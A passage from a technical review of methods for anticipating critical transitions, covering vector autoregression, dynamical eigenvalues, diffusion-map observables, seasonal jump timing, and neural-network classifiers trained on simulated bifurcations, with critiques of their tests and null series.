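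However, the direction that varies most is not always the one that recovers most slowly. In the earlier masking example, the variance of the slowing direction starts at 1 and that of the stable direction stays at 9. If the analyst now records both, the largest eigenvalue stays at 9 until the slowing variance, which grows as 1/√|L|, passes it. That happens only when |L| is 0.012 and 99% of the distance to the tipping point is gone. Meanwhile, the largest eigenvalue's share of the total falls from 90% to 50%, which would wrongly suggest that the system is becoming more stable.

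Vector autoregression avoids this by measuring recovery directly. It is the many-variable version of regressing each reading on the previous one:

$$X_{n+1} = c + A\,X_n + \text{noise}$$

Here X is the list of measured variables, c is a list of constants and A is a matrix whose entries show how much each variable's next value depends on every variable's present value. Suppose that a fit to monthly deviations of algae (a) and the animals that graze on them (g) gives

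$$a_{n+1} = 0.9\,a_n - 0.2\,g_n, \qquad g_{n+1} = 0.2\,a_n + 0.9\,g_n$$

plus independent noise of equal strength in each. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9 ± 0.2i. Their size, 0.92, is the factor by which a disturbance shrinks each month, which makes the restoring rate 0.08 per month. Their angle in the complex plane shows that the disturbance also swings back and forth, with a period of 29 months. The lag-1 autocorrelation of either series would be 0.90, and a variable with no tendency to oscillate could produce that too.

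In *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression*, Hobden, Ritchie and Ashwin tested the method on three simulated systems, each with two variables. To get continuous-time eigenvalues, they took the matrix logarithm of A and divided it by the time between readings. The real part of each eigenvalue is the negative of a recovery rate.

The estimated leading eigenvalue rose towards zero before the fold, as theory predicts. The autocorrelation of the slow variable showed much the same trend, while that of the fast variable showed none. The matrix fit therefore added little to what the slow variable alone would have shown, but it could be used without knowing which variable to track.

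Before the subcritical Hopf bifurcation (the abrupt kind), the fit usually gave a pair of eigenvalues with the same real part, the mark of an approaching oscillation. At one early stage it missed the oscillation and gave two separate real values. Autocorrelation also rose clearly in both variables. Hobden and colleagues attribute the rise to a window much longer than the oscillation, but with their settings the window covers about 25 time units, only slightly longer than the 21 units of one oscillation. A better explanation is that the readings were only 0.1 units apart, far less than a quarter of a cycle.

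The method was most useful before a singular Hopf bifurcation, which can occur when one variable changes much faster than another. In this test the fast variable was about 100 times faster. The model's equations give these recovery rates as the control parameter λ falls to its threshold at zero:

| λ | Distance covered | Slower recovery rate | Faster recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.8 | 127 |
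| 0.2 | 50% | 2 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 5.8 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 5.4, oscillating | 5.4, oscillating |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.0, oscillating | 1.0, oscillating |

For three quarters of the approach to the regime shift, the slowest recovery gets about seven times faster. An analyst who tracks only the leading eigenvalue would conclude that the system was becoming more stable. But the system is losing stability in the fast direction, where the recovery rate drops steadily until the two rates meet and the system begins to oscillate. In the simulation, autocorrelation fell in one variable and rose unevenly in the other.

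Hobden and colleagues suggest extending the trend in the faster rate to estimate when the system will tip, but warn that this estimate will be too early. For example, a straight line through the table's values at 50% and 75% of the way to the bifurcation reaches zero at 88%.

To detect the fast rate, an analyst needs readings at intervals about as short as the fast direction's recovery time. The simulation gave one every 0.005 time units. With one every 0.5 units, a disturbance in the fast direction would have vanished long before the next reading, and the analyst could have measured only the misleading slow rate.

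The method also needs more data than autocorrelation does. A matrix for ten variables has 100 entries to estimate, and even these two-variable systems had 1,000 readings per window for the singular Hopf case and 1,250 for the fold. To put error bars on the eigenvalues, Hobden and colleagues drew 1,000 random matrices from within the standard errors of the fitted one and looked at how much the eigenvalues varied. Those error bars don't account for errors caused by fitting the wrong model. For example, a slow drift in conditions can appear in the fit as an extra, slowly recovering direction.

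### One series and its own past

Often there is only one series. Delay embedding makes up for the missing variables with earlier readings of the one that was measured. In the example above, and without noise, the algae alone obey

$$a_{n+1} = 1.8\,a_n - 0.85\,a_{n-1}$$

This equation can be written as a matrix acting on the pair (aₙ, aₙ₋₁), and that matrix has the same eigenvalues as before, 0.9 ± 0.2i. The previous month's algae value contains the information about the grazers.

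In *Anticipating the occurrence and type of critical transitions*, Grziwotz, Chang and colleagues (2023) use this idea to build an indicator called the dynamical eigenvalue. Within a moving window, they represent each moment by a list of E readings spaced τ apart. For each moment, they fit a linear prediction of the next value, giving most weight to moments when the system was in a similar state. The weight is exp(−θd/d̄), where d is the distance between the two states, d̄ is the average distance and θ sets how local the fit is. With θ = 0, every moment counts equally and the fit is an ordinary regression. The coefficients give a matrix for each moment, and the indicator is the average of these matrices' dominant eigenvalues over part of the window. Because the fits are local, the system doesn't have to be near a steady state.

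The analyst has to choose E, τ and the window length. *Dynamical Eigen-Value (DEV) analysis* (2023), a protocol for the method, recommends trying many combinations and keeping the one that predicts best.

In discrete time, a state loses stability when the dominant eigenvalue reaches size 1. It arrives at +1 before a fold, at −1 before a period doubling (when a population starts to alternate between high and low years, say) and at a complex value before a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time relative of the Hopf. In three simulated systems, one of each type, the estimate rose to 1 at the threshold and arrived at the right place. Grziwotz and colleagues then applied it to five real records, with 300 readings in the last window before each transition:

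| Record | Size of the eigenvalue in the last window | Type inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria under increasing light | 0.99 | Fold |
| Onset of voice as airflow rises | 0.99 | Neimark–Sacker |
| Energy supply of plant cells losing oxygen | 1.01 | Fold |
| Carbonate in sediments at the end of greenhouse Earth | 0.91 | Fold |
| Power grid before the 1996 blackout | 0.99 | Fold |

These values seem less meaningful on their own, without a trend, than Grziwotz and colleagues argue. An eigenvalue of 0.99 means that a disturbance shrinks by 1% in one step, and any stable system will give a value like that if the steps are short enough. For example, a system with a restoring rate of 2 does so when readings are taken every 0.005 time units. The rise in the eigenvalue is better evidence than its level, but all five records ended in a transition, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm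 rate. The blackout is also a doubtful case because in Heßler and Kamps's later fit, the noise jumped before the system lost stability.

The eigenvalue also isn't enough to justify the label "fold", because it approaches +1 before a transcritical bifurcation as well, as Bury and colleagues set out in their comparison of bifurcations. It is useful for separating oscillating from non-oscillating transitions, but it cannot separate abrupt transitions from gradual ones. Eigenvalues from vector autoregression have the same limitation.

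Noise lowers the estimated eigenvalue, because purely random readings have an eigenvalue of zero. In noisy simulations the estimate still rose but often stayed below 1 at the threshold, and the predator–prey model with the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation was especially sensitive to measurement error. Grziwotz and colleagues suggest checking the estimate by correlating the one-step predictions with the values that followed. When that correlation was above about 0.8, the estimated eigenvalue was hardly distinguishable from the true one.

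Embedding also recovers only dynamics that affect the measured variable. In simulated communities of many weakly linked species, the eigenvalue rose for most species, but for some it did not reach 1 before the transition. In a model of connected habitat patches, embedding several patches together gave a warning, but the record from one patch did not. A trained reservoir computer can also estimate the eigenvalues in place of local fits, but training it brings its own problems.

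### Searching for the quantity that slows down

Vector autoregression is used to find a slow direction, which is a weighted sum of the variables. Lohmann and Gottwald (2025), in *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, allow the slow quantity to be a nonlinear function of the variables.

Imagine a thousand copies of a lake, each started in a different state. Random disturbances spread them out, and their distribution settles into a permanent shape. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how it settles, and its solution is a sum of patterns that each fade at their own rate:

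$$P(x,t) = \sum_n c_n\,\psi_n(x)\,e^{\lambda_n t}$$

P is the share of copies near state x at time t, and cₙ is the starting amount of pattern ψₙ. The pattern ψ₀ is the permanent shape, with λ₀ = 0. If the lake has two valleys and the noise is weak, ψ₁ fades extremely slowly, because it can fade only as copies cross the hilltop. Near a threshold, ψ₂ describes the slowest recovery within the valley, and λ₂ approaches zero.

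Each pattern has a counterpart φₙ, which assigns every state a number that measures how strongly starting there still affects the average outcome later. Lohmann and Gottwald propose monitoring φ₂ because it responds most to movements towards the hilltop. For a single valley with the linear equation dy = −ky dt + s dW, the slowest φₙ to fade is y, and its rate is the restoring rate k, so the method extends the ordinary theory.

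Nobody can write down the Fokker–Planck equation of a real lake. Lohmann and Gottwald estimate the slow quantity from data with an algorithm called a diffusion map:

1. Take the data from the period closest to the suspected threshold and scale every variable to the same variance.
2. Give each pair of recorded states a weight exp(−d²/ε²), where d is the distance between them and ε sets what counts as close.
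3. Turn the weights into the probabilities of a random walk from one recorded state to another, and compute the pattern that this walk takes longest to erase. Its value at each state is the new observable.
4. Calculate the same observable for earlier data and compare the variances.

The algorithm finds the observable without using the dates of the readings. It infers slowness from the shape of the data cloud, assuming that the system moves as if rolling downhill in a landscape. The readings therefore do not need to be evenly spaced, but the method is only approximate for systems whose state also circulates.

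Lohmann and Gottwald tested how well different observables predict the date of a shift in a two-variable system approaching a fold. For each observable, they estimated k² from autocorrelation and extended it in a straight line to zero. With the variable x, this worked only close to the threshold. With y, the early data gave a date far too late. With x − y, the method gave no date before the point at which noise would have tipped the system. The diffusion-map observable was the most accurate, even far from the threshold. Even a good observable leaves some error, because k² falls in a straight line only near the fold. In a system with only one variable, where there is no observable to choose, a line through the first half of the record dated a shift at about 390 when it came at about 420.

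The harder test used the global ocean model in which Lohmann and colleagues had already compared 83 quantities before a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. This time the algorithm used the 83 series without any information about the edge state. The data came from four simulations of 33,000 years, each with a fixed freshwater input. From the lowest input to the highest, the variance of deep North Atlantic salinity, the best single quantity, grew 12-fold, while the variance of an observable built from the whole map of deep-ocean salinity grew 21-fold. That observable's pattern closely matched the edge state.

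But the algorithm singled out this pattern only in the last simulation, more than nine tenths of the way from the lowest input to the collapse. In the two simulations furthest from the collapse, this pattern was not among the two slowest, and in the third it ranked second. The slowest was a swing in deep-ocean density unrelated to the collapse. Lohmann and Gottwald concede that a reliable warning may come only when the system is very close to its threshold, perhaps when the risk of a chance shift is already substantial. Observations of the deep ocean also cover far less than 33,000 years.

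### Systems that jump every season

All these methods measure recovery towards a state that changes slowly. In the seasonal model of Suerhoff and colleagues, which jumps between two states in every cycle, the regime shift is that the jumps stop. Its equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - \tfrac{1}{3}x^3 + D\cos(\omega t) + \text{noise}$$

The landscape has two valleys, and the seasonal forcing tilts it first one way and then the other. If the amplitude D is above 2/3, each tilt removes one valley and the system jumps to the other. Below 2/3, both valleys remain all year and the system stays in one of them.

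Mathematicians usually handle periodic forcing by looking at the system only once per cycle, which turns the problem into one without seasons, as Hastings and colleagues describe. Stability then depends on the Floquet multiplier, the fraction of a small disturbance that remains after a full cycle. It should rise to 1 as the cycle loses stability.

The multiplier is useless under slow forcing because a disturbance has the whole cycle to die out. The simulated cycles lasted 225 time units. If the restoring rate averages 1 over the cycle, the multiplier is e⁻²²⁵, or about 10⁻⁹⁸. If the average rate halves, the multiplier rises to about 10⁻⁴⁹. Even the slightest noise would make these two values indistinguishable in any record.

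The timing of the jump, by contrast, changes visibly. One valley disappears when the forcing passes 2/3, which happens before the peak of the forcing by a phase of

$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{2}{3D}\right)$$

In a cycle of 225 units, the forcing passes the threshold 35 units before its peak when D is 1.2, 26 when D is 0.9 and 11 when D is 0.7. The system then takes some time to jump, and this delay is longer when the forcing passes the threshold more slowly, growing by about two thirds as D falls from 1.2 to 0.7. Both effects make the jump later, so a seasonal switch that comes later each year relative to the forcing is a warning that it may fail to happen at all.

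Suerhoff and colleagues simulated 1,000 records of about eleven cycles. In each, D started at 1.2 and fell steadily to a final value drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.9. They discarded everything after the first missed jump and computed trends in the average timing of the jumps, the spread of that timing, and the variance and autocorrelation between jumps. A linear classifier then used these trends to distinguish the records that broke down from those that did not. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 87%, compared with 50% for guessing.

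Average timing contributed by far the most. Leaving it out lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, and leaving out any one of the others lowered it by less than 1. When the researchers scrambled one trend at a time instead, the drop was 0.32 for average timing, 0.04 for autocorrelation, and less than 0.01 for variance and for the spread of timing.

The test design favoured jump timing. Every run started from the same amplitude, so the runs that broke down were mostly those in which the amplitude fell fastest, and jump timing tracks the amplitude closely. With different starting amplitudes, a run with fast drift could end well short of the threshold while one with slow drift crossed it. Timing also helps only if the analyst knows the phase of the forcing and can recognise a jump. Those conditions are often realistic for a monsoon or seasonal sea ice, and a record of eleven cycles is short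 enough to be practical.

### Spectra, recurrences and networks

The power spectrum can also suggest the type of transition. Bury and colleagues fitted three curves to the spectrum of a simulated harvested population: the shape expected before a fold, the shape expected before a Hopf bifurcation, and a flat line for white noise. Before the transition, the fold shape had the best AIC score in 98 of 100 runs approaching a fold, and the Hopf shape had the best score in 98 of 100 runs approaching a two-year cycle.

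The spectral peak grows faster than the variance as recovery slows, so it can still rise when weakening disturbances keep the variance from rising. However, in the earlier fold example with noise proportional to the state, the peak stays level.

Recurrence measures begin with the same delay embedding as the dynamical eigenvalue. The analyst plots every pair of times at which the system was in nearly the same state as a point on a square grid. Diagonal lines appear where the system repeated a sequence of states, and vertical lines where it lingered in one. *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems* (George, Kachhara and Ambika, 2021) reviews indicators based on the share of points in such lines. Two of these indicators, computed from the brightness of the star Betelgeuse from 1980 to 2019, showed a trend and reached the 95% confidence limit before the star dimmed sharply.

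The marks can also be treated as links in a network that connects similar moments. In a combustion chamber, the average number of steps between moments in this network fell as violent pressure oscillations approached, and rose again as the flame neared blowout. An analyst therefore has to know which transition to expect in order to interpret the trend. Most of the evidence comes from single cases like these, chosen because a transition occurred, and it doesn't show how often the measures would change in a stable system.

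Other networks link variables instead of moments in time. As recovery slows along one direction, the variables involved move together more closely. Suppose two genes share a slow component with a variance of 1, and each also has independent noise with a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.5, and it rises to 0.91 if the shared variance grows tenfold. Dynamic network biomarkers apply this to disease by searching thousands of genes or proteins for a group whose members fluctuate more strongly and become more correlated with each other but less correlated with everything else.

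Model-free signals appeal to medical researchers because they don't require a model of the cell, which is the reason *The decrease of consistence probability* gives for using one. But that paper and *Ultralow‐Dimensionality Reduction for Identifying Critical Transitions by Spatial‐Temporal PCA* both assume a fixed point that loses stability when some slowly changing factor reaches a critical value, and a disease may not begin that way. Correlations also rise when an outside disturbance, such as an infection or a drug, affects many genes at once. A search through thousands of genes will nearly always find some tightly correlated group, so the group needs testing on patients whose data weren't used to select it.

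George and colleagues describe a similar pattern in mental health. Variance, autocorrelation and the correlations between moods all changed in the weeks before one person's episode of depression. Because the data covered several moods, each recorded many times, the search was much smaller than in genetics. But one person's data are not enough to estimate how often the same pattern appears without an episode.

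## Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Each method described so far computes a quantity chosen from theory, such as a variance, an eigenvalue or the height of a spectral peak. A classifier instead learns what to look for from examples. Researchers give a program many records, each labeled with what happened next, and the program adjusts its internal constants until it can predict the labels from the records alone. It can use any pattern that distinguishes records with different labels, including patterns nobody has thought of.

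Training a classifier takes many thousands of examples, and nobody has data from thousands of lakes that turned turbid. Researchers therefore train classifiers on simulations and hope the classifiers will also work on real lakes.

### Why simulations can stand in for real systems

A theorem shows that near a bifurcation, even a system with many variables ends up moving along only one or two slow directions. Its motion there follows a short equation typical of that bifurcation, called the normal form, such as dx/dt = r − x² for the fold. A large and varied enough library of simulated systems should therefore include some that fluctuate much as the real system does.

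A classifier might also get more out of those fluctuations than variance and autocorrelation do. If y is again the distance from the valley floor and k the restoring rate, the full equation of motion, apart from the noise, is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y + c_2\,y^2 + c_3\,y^3 + \dots$$

The theory of variance and autocorrelation uses only the first term. In the fold example, c₂ is −1, and for a typical fluctuation the second term is 0.5% of the first at L = −1 but 16% at L = −0.01. The higher-order terms become noticeable as the system nears the threshold, and Bury and colleagues reasoned in 2021 that a neural network could learn to recognise their effects.

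Those terms can't identify every bifurcation, though. Measured from the stable equilibrium, the normal forms of the fold and the transcritical bifurcation are the same equation, dy/dt = −ky − y². As the system approaches the bifurcation, k falls with the square root of the remaining distance for a fold, but in direct proportion to that distance for a transcritical bifurcation. A classifier therefore has to distinguish the two by how the fluctuations change over the record.

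The labels matter as much as the simulations. An early attempt, *Training LSTM-neural networks on early warning signals of declining cooperation* (2020), used simulated games in which players contribute to a common pot. In one of its training sets, a 500-step stretch counted as a warning if its lag-1 autocorrelation was above 0.4 and as safe if it was below 0.1. A network can learn to recognise autocorrelation from such labels, but they don't train it to detect any other warning sign.

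### The 2021 classifier

Bury and colleagues took their labels from the equations instead. They built their training library in five steps:

1. Write down a random system with two variables. The rate of change of each variable is a polynomial with ten terms, from a constant up to cubes. Draw the 20 coefficients at random, set half of them to zero and make the cubic ones negative, which helps to stop the system from running off to infinity.
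2. Simulate the system without noise, and discard it unless it settles into a steady state.
3. Vary each remaining coefficient between −5 and 5, and use a standard program to find any fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation along the way.
4. For each bifurcation, simulate the system twice with white noise, once with the coefficient moving steadily to the bifurcation and once with everything fixed. The fixed runs form a fourth, neutral class.
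5. If noise tips the system early, discard everything after the jump. Keep the last 500 or 1,500 readings, subtract a smooth curve and divide by the average size of what remains.

The result was 500,000 series of 500 readings each and 200,000 series of 1,500 readings each. The division in the last step removes the absolute size of the fluctuations, so the network can use only their shape and how they change.

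The network has two main parts. A convolutional layer slides short filters along the record, and each filter responds to a particular local pattern. A recurrent long short-term memory (LSTM) layer then processes the filters' output in order and retains information from earlier stretches, so it can relate late fluctuations to early ones. The network outputs four probabilities that add up to 1, one each for fold, Hopf, transcritical and neutral. Bury and colleagues trained ten networks on stretches from anywhere in the simulated runs and ten on stretches that ended at the bifurcation, then averaged the outputs of all 20.

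They first tested the networks on simulations held back from training. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases that a classifier finds with the share of its verdicts that are right, was 84.2% for the shorter series and 88.2% for the longer ones. Those simulations came from the same library, so the harder test was on systems from outside it. There, Bury and colleagues compared the classifier with the trends in variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, using the last fifth of each record:

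| Record | Transition | Null series | Clear win for the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvested population (model) | Fold | Model with fixed conditions | Yes |
| Consumer and resource (model) | Hopf | Model with fixed conditions | Yes |
| Consumer and resource (model) | Transcritical | Model with fixed conditions | Yes |
| Opinion on vaccines (model) | Transcritical | Model with fixed conditions | Yes |
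| Infections in the same model | Transcritical | Model with fixed conditions | No, all three near chance |
| Mediterranean sediments, 26 series | Loss of oxygen | Simulated from the first fifth of each record | Yes |
| Air duct with a heated mesh, 19 runs | Hopf | Real runs at fixed voltage | Yes |
| Ancient climate shifts, 7 records | Various | Simulated from the first fifth of each record | No, level with autocorrelation |

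When the methods were limited to the 60% to 80% stretch of each record, the classifier outperformed both indicators in every comparison except the one on infections. This suggests it can warn earlier, although Bury and colleagues note that proving this would take more statistical tests. The classifier also usually identified the right type of bifurcation. Its weakest result was for the air duct, where it predicted the correct type, Hopf, only slightly more often than fold, perhaps because the researchers had thinned the data to fit the network.

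Some of these wins were easier than they look. In the consumer–resource model, autocorrelation fell before the Hopf bifurcation, as theory predicts when readings are far enough apart, but the scoring counted only a rise as a warning, so variance was the only meaningful comparison. The null series for the sediments and the ancient climate came from a simple random process with constant properties, so almost any record that changes over time, for whatever reason, would stand out from them. The air duct gives better evidence because its null series were real measurements.

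### Other training libraries

Deb and colleagues trained their network, EWSNet, on nine models from biology, ecology and climate science instead of random equations. It sorts records into abrupt transitions, smooth transitions and no transition, and it correctly classified 99.46% of new simulations with white noise and 95.93% of those with coloured noise. A much simpler classifier, a random forest that averages many decision trees, reached 97.77% and 89.79% using only the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation. So with white noise, most of the benefit came from training a classifier and little from using a neural network. They also left out one model at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. Accuracy was between 64% and 100% for six of the eight models they tried and zero for the other two, while random guessing would have been right a third of the time. They suspect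 that leaving out either of those two models left too few training examples of systems that start in a low state. On real records with a known outcome, EWSNet was right in 9 of 13 cases, including six of the eight climate shifts from the 2008 study by Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues.

In *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (2023), Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues trained a network only on simulated magnets. In the Ising model, each site on a grid points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Alignment across the grid appears or disappears smoothly as the temperature crosses a critical value, and it flips abruptly when an outside magnetic field reverses. The network received 12 statistics from each simulation: variance, skewness, kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and autocorrelation at three lags, each computed once over space and once over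 time. It then gave warnings in two models unrelated to magnets, with an AUC of up to 0.94 for vegetation that collapses into desert and up to 0.97 for brine moving through sea ice. This is good evidence that different transitions share warning patterns, and since the inputs were mostly familiar indicators, it also suggests that those indicators are more useful in combination. Results were mixed on abrupt shifts in four global climate models, where the AUC ranged from 0.90 to below 0.5. Dylewsky and colleagues point out that a climate model can shift suddenly without losing stability, so some of these shifts may not have had a detectable warning.

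Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, extended the approach to systems that change in steps, such as insect populations or the intervals between heartbeats. They simulated training data from the normal forms of five bifurcations, including period doubling and the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, with random higher-order terms added. With data up to the bifurcation, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.85 for identifying the type and 0.97 for detecting whether any bifurcation was coming. With data from the middle of the run, the scores were 0.66 and 0.79. They also tested the classifier on clusters of chick heart cells treated with a drug that can make long and short beats alternate. It correctly identified period doubling in 16 of 23 records, but was only slightly better than variance at separating those records from 23 null series,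 which came from clusters whose rhythm did not change. A user has to know in advance that the system changes in steps, because the classifier was not trained on continuous systems.

This classifier identified folds reliably but often confused transcritical bifurcations with pitchforks, in which a steady state splits into two symmetrical ones. Folds and transcritical bifurcations have the same quadratic term but differ in how the restoring rate falls. In transcritical bifurcations and pitchforks, the restoring rate falls in the same way but the nonlinear terms differ. The classifier therefore seems to rely mainly on how the restoring rate falls and much less on the higher-order terms, which were the original reason for using a network. It does use them somewhat, since it separated transcritical bifurcations from pitchforks better than chance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the fold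 simulations also started from a different range of restoring rates. Bury and colleagues said they did not know whether the 2021 network used the higher-order terms at all.

### Flickering

Strong noise can push a system into the alternative state and back several times before it stays there. This flickering is a different kind of warning from critical slowing down, because the system no longer remains near one valley floor. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained networks of the same convolutional and recurrent type to detect it. Their simulated systems follow

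$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p - x + \text{(random polynomial in } x\text{)} + \text{noise}$$

In 2,000 training series, the control parameter p moved from a safe value to the threshold, with enough noise to cause flickering on the way. In another 2,000, p stayed at the safe value. The networks received both the record and its variance in a sliding window. Six networks covered different time scales, with windows of 5,000 to 10,000 readings.

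The test used six other equations, with null series designed to be hard to classify by variance. In the null series, conditions stayed fixed but the noise grew stronger and then weaker during the middle third of the record, so variance rose even though the system never entered the alternative state. The AUC for variance was close to 0.5 in most of the six systems. The networks did much better in all six, although their training data included no noise of changing strength.

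Variance was a poor baseline for this test. In theory, stronger noise leaves autocorrelation unchanged as long as the system stays near equilibrium, so autocorrelation might have worked where variance failed. A simple histogram could also have revealed the second state. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues tried neither, so their result shows that the networks can recognise visits to a second state, but not that a network is needed to do so.

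Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also applied the networks to five real records. The networks detected flickering in two body-temperature records from edible dormice, small rodents that alternate between torpor and normal temperature around hibernation, and in a lake-sediment record from southern Ethiopia, where wet and dry spells alternated before the region dried out permanently about 5,000 years ago. They detected none in two other dormouse records. These two results are better counted as misses, because the researchers write that both records contain flickering, though they also present the results partly as a sign that the method avoids false alarms. They attribute the failure to detect flickering to temperature spikes with a spacing unlike any in the training data.

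### Rate-induced tipping

Classifiers can also help with shifts that happen because conditions change too fast. Critical slowing down doesn't warn of these shifts if the change speeds up abruptly, but the system's slow movement may still reveal them. In the earlier example, the valley suddenly starts to slide at a speed of 1.1, and the system crosses the hilltop after 8 time units. After 2 units, the system is 0.77 behind the valley floor, compared with 0.58 at a safe speed of 0.9. If the noise were the same as in the fold example, where typical fluctuations are between 0.01 and 0.03, a classifier trained on this system's responses could tell the two cases apart 6 units before the crossing.

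Researchers have trained a network on three simple systems with rate-induced tipping, in which noise and drifting conditions determine whether each run tips. The network estimates the probability of tipping, and an analysis of the readings that most influenced its estimates found recognisable patterns well before the event. In the example, the information is in the lag itself, so subtracting a smooth curve would remove most of it. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, that leaving the trend in the data may help a classifier when a system is far from equilibrium.

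### Learning from examples of the same system

All these classifiers apply what they learned in training to every system, unchanged. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, May 2026) introduced TipPFN, a classifier that can also use examples from the system it is predicting. Along with the record in question, a user can supply a few earlier records from the same system and state how close the system was to its threshold at each moment. TipPFN uses these examples without further training. This is in-context learning, the same ability that lets a language model follow a pattern after a few examples in a prompt.

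TipPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its training data came from about 120,000 artificial systems. Each system has a simple two-variable core with a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, and the core drives up to 14 other variables through random connections. Those other variables were kept stable, so any loss of stability came from the core. The network received between one and 16 of the variables, and often not the ones that mattered most. Each system produced six runs. Conditions moved to the threshold in some runs, while in others they approached it without crossing, moved away from it or stayed constant. One run served as the question, and up to three others as examples with answers.

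The network does not choose between types of bifurcation. It estimates the relative distance to criticality,

$$\Lambda = 1 - \tilde\lambda$$

where λ̃ is the control parameter on a scale from 0 at a safe starting value to 1 at the bifurcation. So Λ falls from 1 to 0 as the threshold approaches. The output is a range of plausible values, which approximates the answer that Bayesian statistics would give to someone who knew exactly how the researchers had generated the artificial systems. At each moment the network can use only past and present readings of the record in question. It works with at most 128 readings, far fewer than the 500 that the older networks require.

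Sevinchan and colleagues tested it on 15 systems and averaged the AUC over different lead times. Averaging their results again within four groups of systems gives:

| Systems | TipPFN, no examples | One example | Two examples | 2021 classifier | Classifier for rate-induced tipping | Variance trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same families as in training (3) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
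| Other models with a bifurcation (5) | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Models with rate-induced tipping (4) | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Experiments and patients (3) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Without examples, TipPFN was clearly better than the 2021 classifier only on the families of systems it had trained on. On other models with a bifurcation, the two performed similarly, and on rate-induced tipping TipPFN did no better than chance. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. In a model of the Atlantic circulation with rate-induced tipping, TipPFN's AUC without examples was 0.26, and the 2021 classifier's was 0.10. Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the classifiers usually rated runs that tipped as safer than runs that did not, so relying on them would be worse than having no warning system.

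In the same Atlantic model, two examples raised the AUC from 0.26 to 0.91. Du Plessis and colleagues write that in-context learning lets a network trained on bifurcations generalise to rate-induced and noise-induced tipping with reasonable skill. For rate-induced tipping, these results support this claim only when examples are available. For epileptic seizures recorded with electrodes in the brain, the AUC fell from 0.67 with no examples to 0.36 with one, then rose to 0.82 with two. Perhaps one example shows the network only one of the two possible outcomes.

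The comparison also favoured TipPFN. TipPFN could use several variables and the examples, whereas the older networks had a single series. Those networks needed at least 500 readings, so the researchers stretched or padded shorter records to fit, although they reported the version that worked best. They also chose the settings that gave each method the best average over the same 15 systems used for the reported results.

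A patient with epilepsy may have many seizures on record to use as examples, but a lake that has always been clear has no past transition. In an experiment in which populations of water fleas died out, giving TipPFN simulated extinctions as examples worked at least as well as giving it real ones, even with only 16 readings in each record. Simulations from a reasonably good model may therefore provide examples for systems that have no recorded transitions.

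Sevinchan and colleagues also applied TipPFN without examples to six single records, including one of the 1996 blackout in western North America. It indicated instability about two minutes before the failure became apparent. Heßler and Kamps found a jump in noise strength at roughly the same time, well before their estimate of the grid's stability fell, so TipPFN may have responded to the noise rather than to a loss of stability. In a record of cyanobacteria, its estimate of when the collapse would occur was about a week off. None of these demonstrations included null series, so they give no false-alarm rate.

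### Sensitivity to preprocessing

In 2022, Dablander and Bury published a letter about a weakness in Bury's 2021 classifier. The network needs records that have gone through a detrending filter, even if they had no trend to begin with. This is probably because the filter used in training removes slow fluctuations along with the trend. If a stable record keeps its slow fluctuations, the network may misclassify them as the spectral reddening that precedes a fold.

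Bauch and Anand, in *Reply to Dablander and Bury* (2022), accepted that the network had learned features of the filter as well as features of bifurcations. They compared this to image classifiers that mistake a cat for a dog after a one-pixel change. They advised using the same filter for training, testing and application, and using computing power to include a wider range of bifurcations and noise in the training library instead of a wider range of filters.

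The original study did not follow that rule. Bury and colleagues used a local regression to remove the trend from the training series and the air-duct records, but a bell-shaped moving average for the sediment and ancient climate records. The classifier still performed best on the sediments, so a change of filter does not always ruin its predictions, but the mismatch may have reduced its accuracy on the climate records, where it only matched autocorrelation.

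In 2023, Bury and colleagues avoided much of the problem by training on simulations that needed no detrending. Their results for chick hearts then hardly depended on which of two filters they used, but a filter that followed the data too closely still removed the fluctuations that identify the bifurcation.

Conventional indicators are also sensitive to these choices. In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (2025), detrending strengthened the trends in the indicators and reversed their direction. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found that the best preprocessing differed for each kind of indicator tested, including machine learning. But an analyst can see how a filter changes a variance and repeat the calculation with a different filter, whereas with a network the analyst sees only that the probabilities have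 changed.

### False alarms and unrepresentative null series

Du Plessis and colleagues regard false alarms on systems outside the training set as a remaining weakness of classifiers. The training data helps explain this weakness. In the 2021 library, conditions either change until the system reaches a bifurcation or stay constant. The library has no stable systems whose disturbances grow stronger or become more correlated over time, and none that slow down during a smooth change and then recover. The network's four class probabilities must still add up to 1, so it has to assign a record from any of these systems to a class that doesn't fit. If the network distinguishes the neutral class mainly by its lack of change over time, it will probably classify the record as a bifurcation.

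Bury and colleagues suggested in 2023 that null series should include conditions that wander at random, as they do in nature. TipPFN's training partly does this by including runs that approach the threshold without crossing it and runs that move away from it. The flickering networks also handled noise of changing strength, which is encouraging because they hadn't trained on it. Even so, a training library can only cover the complications its designers thought of. Du Plessis and colleagues consider a representative set of null series crucial before anyone uses a classifier in an operational warning system.

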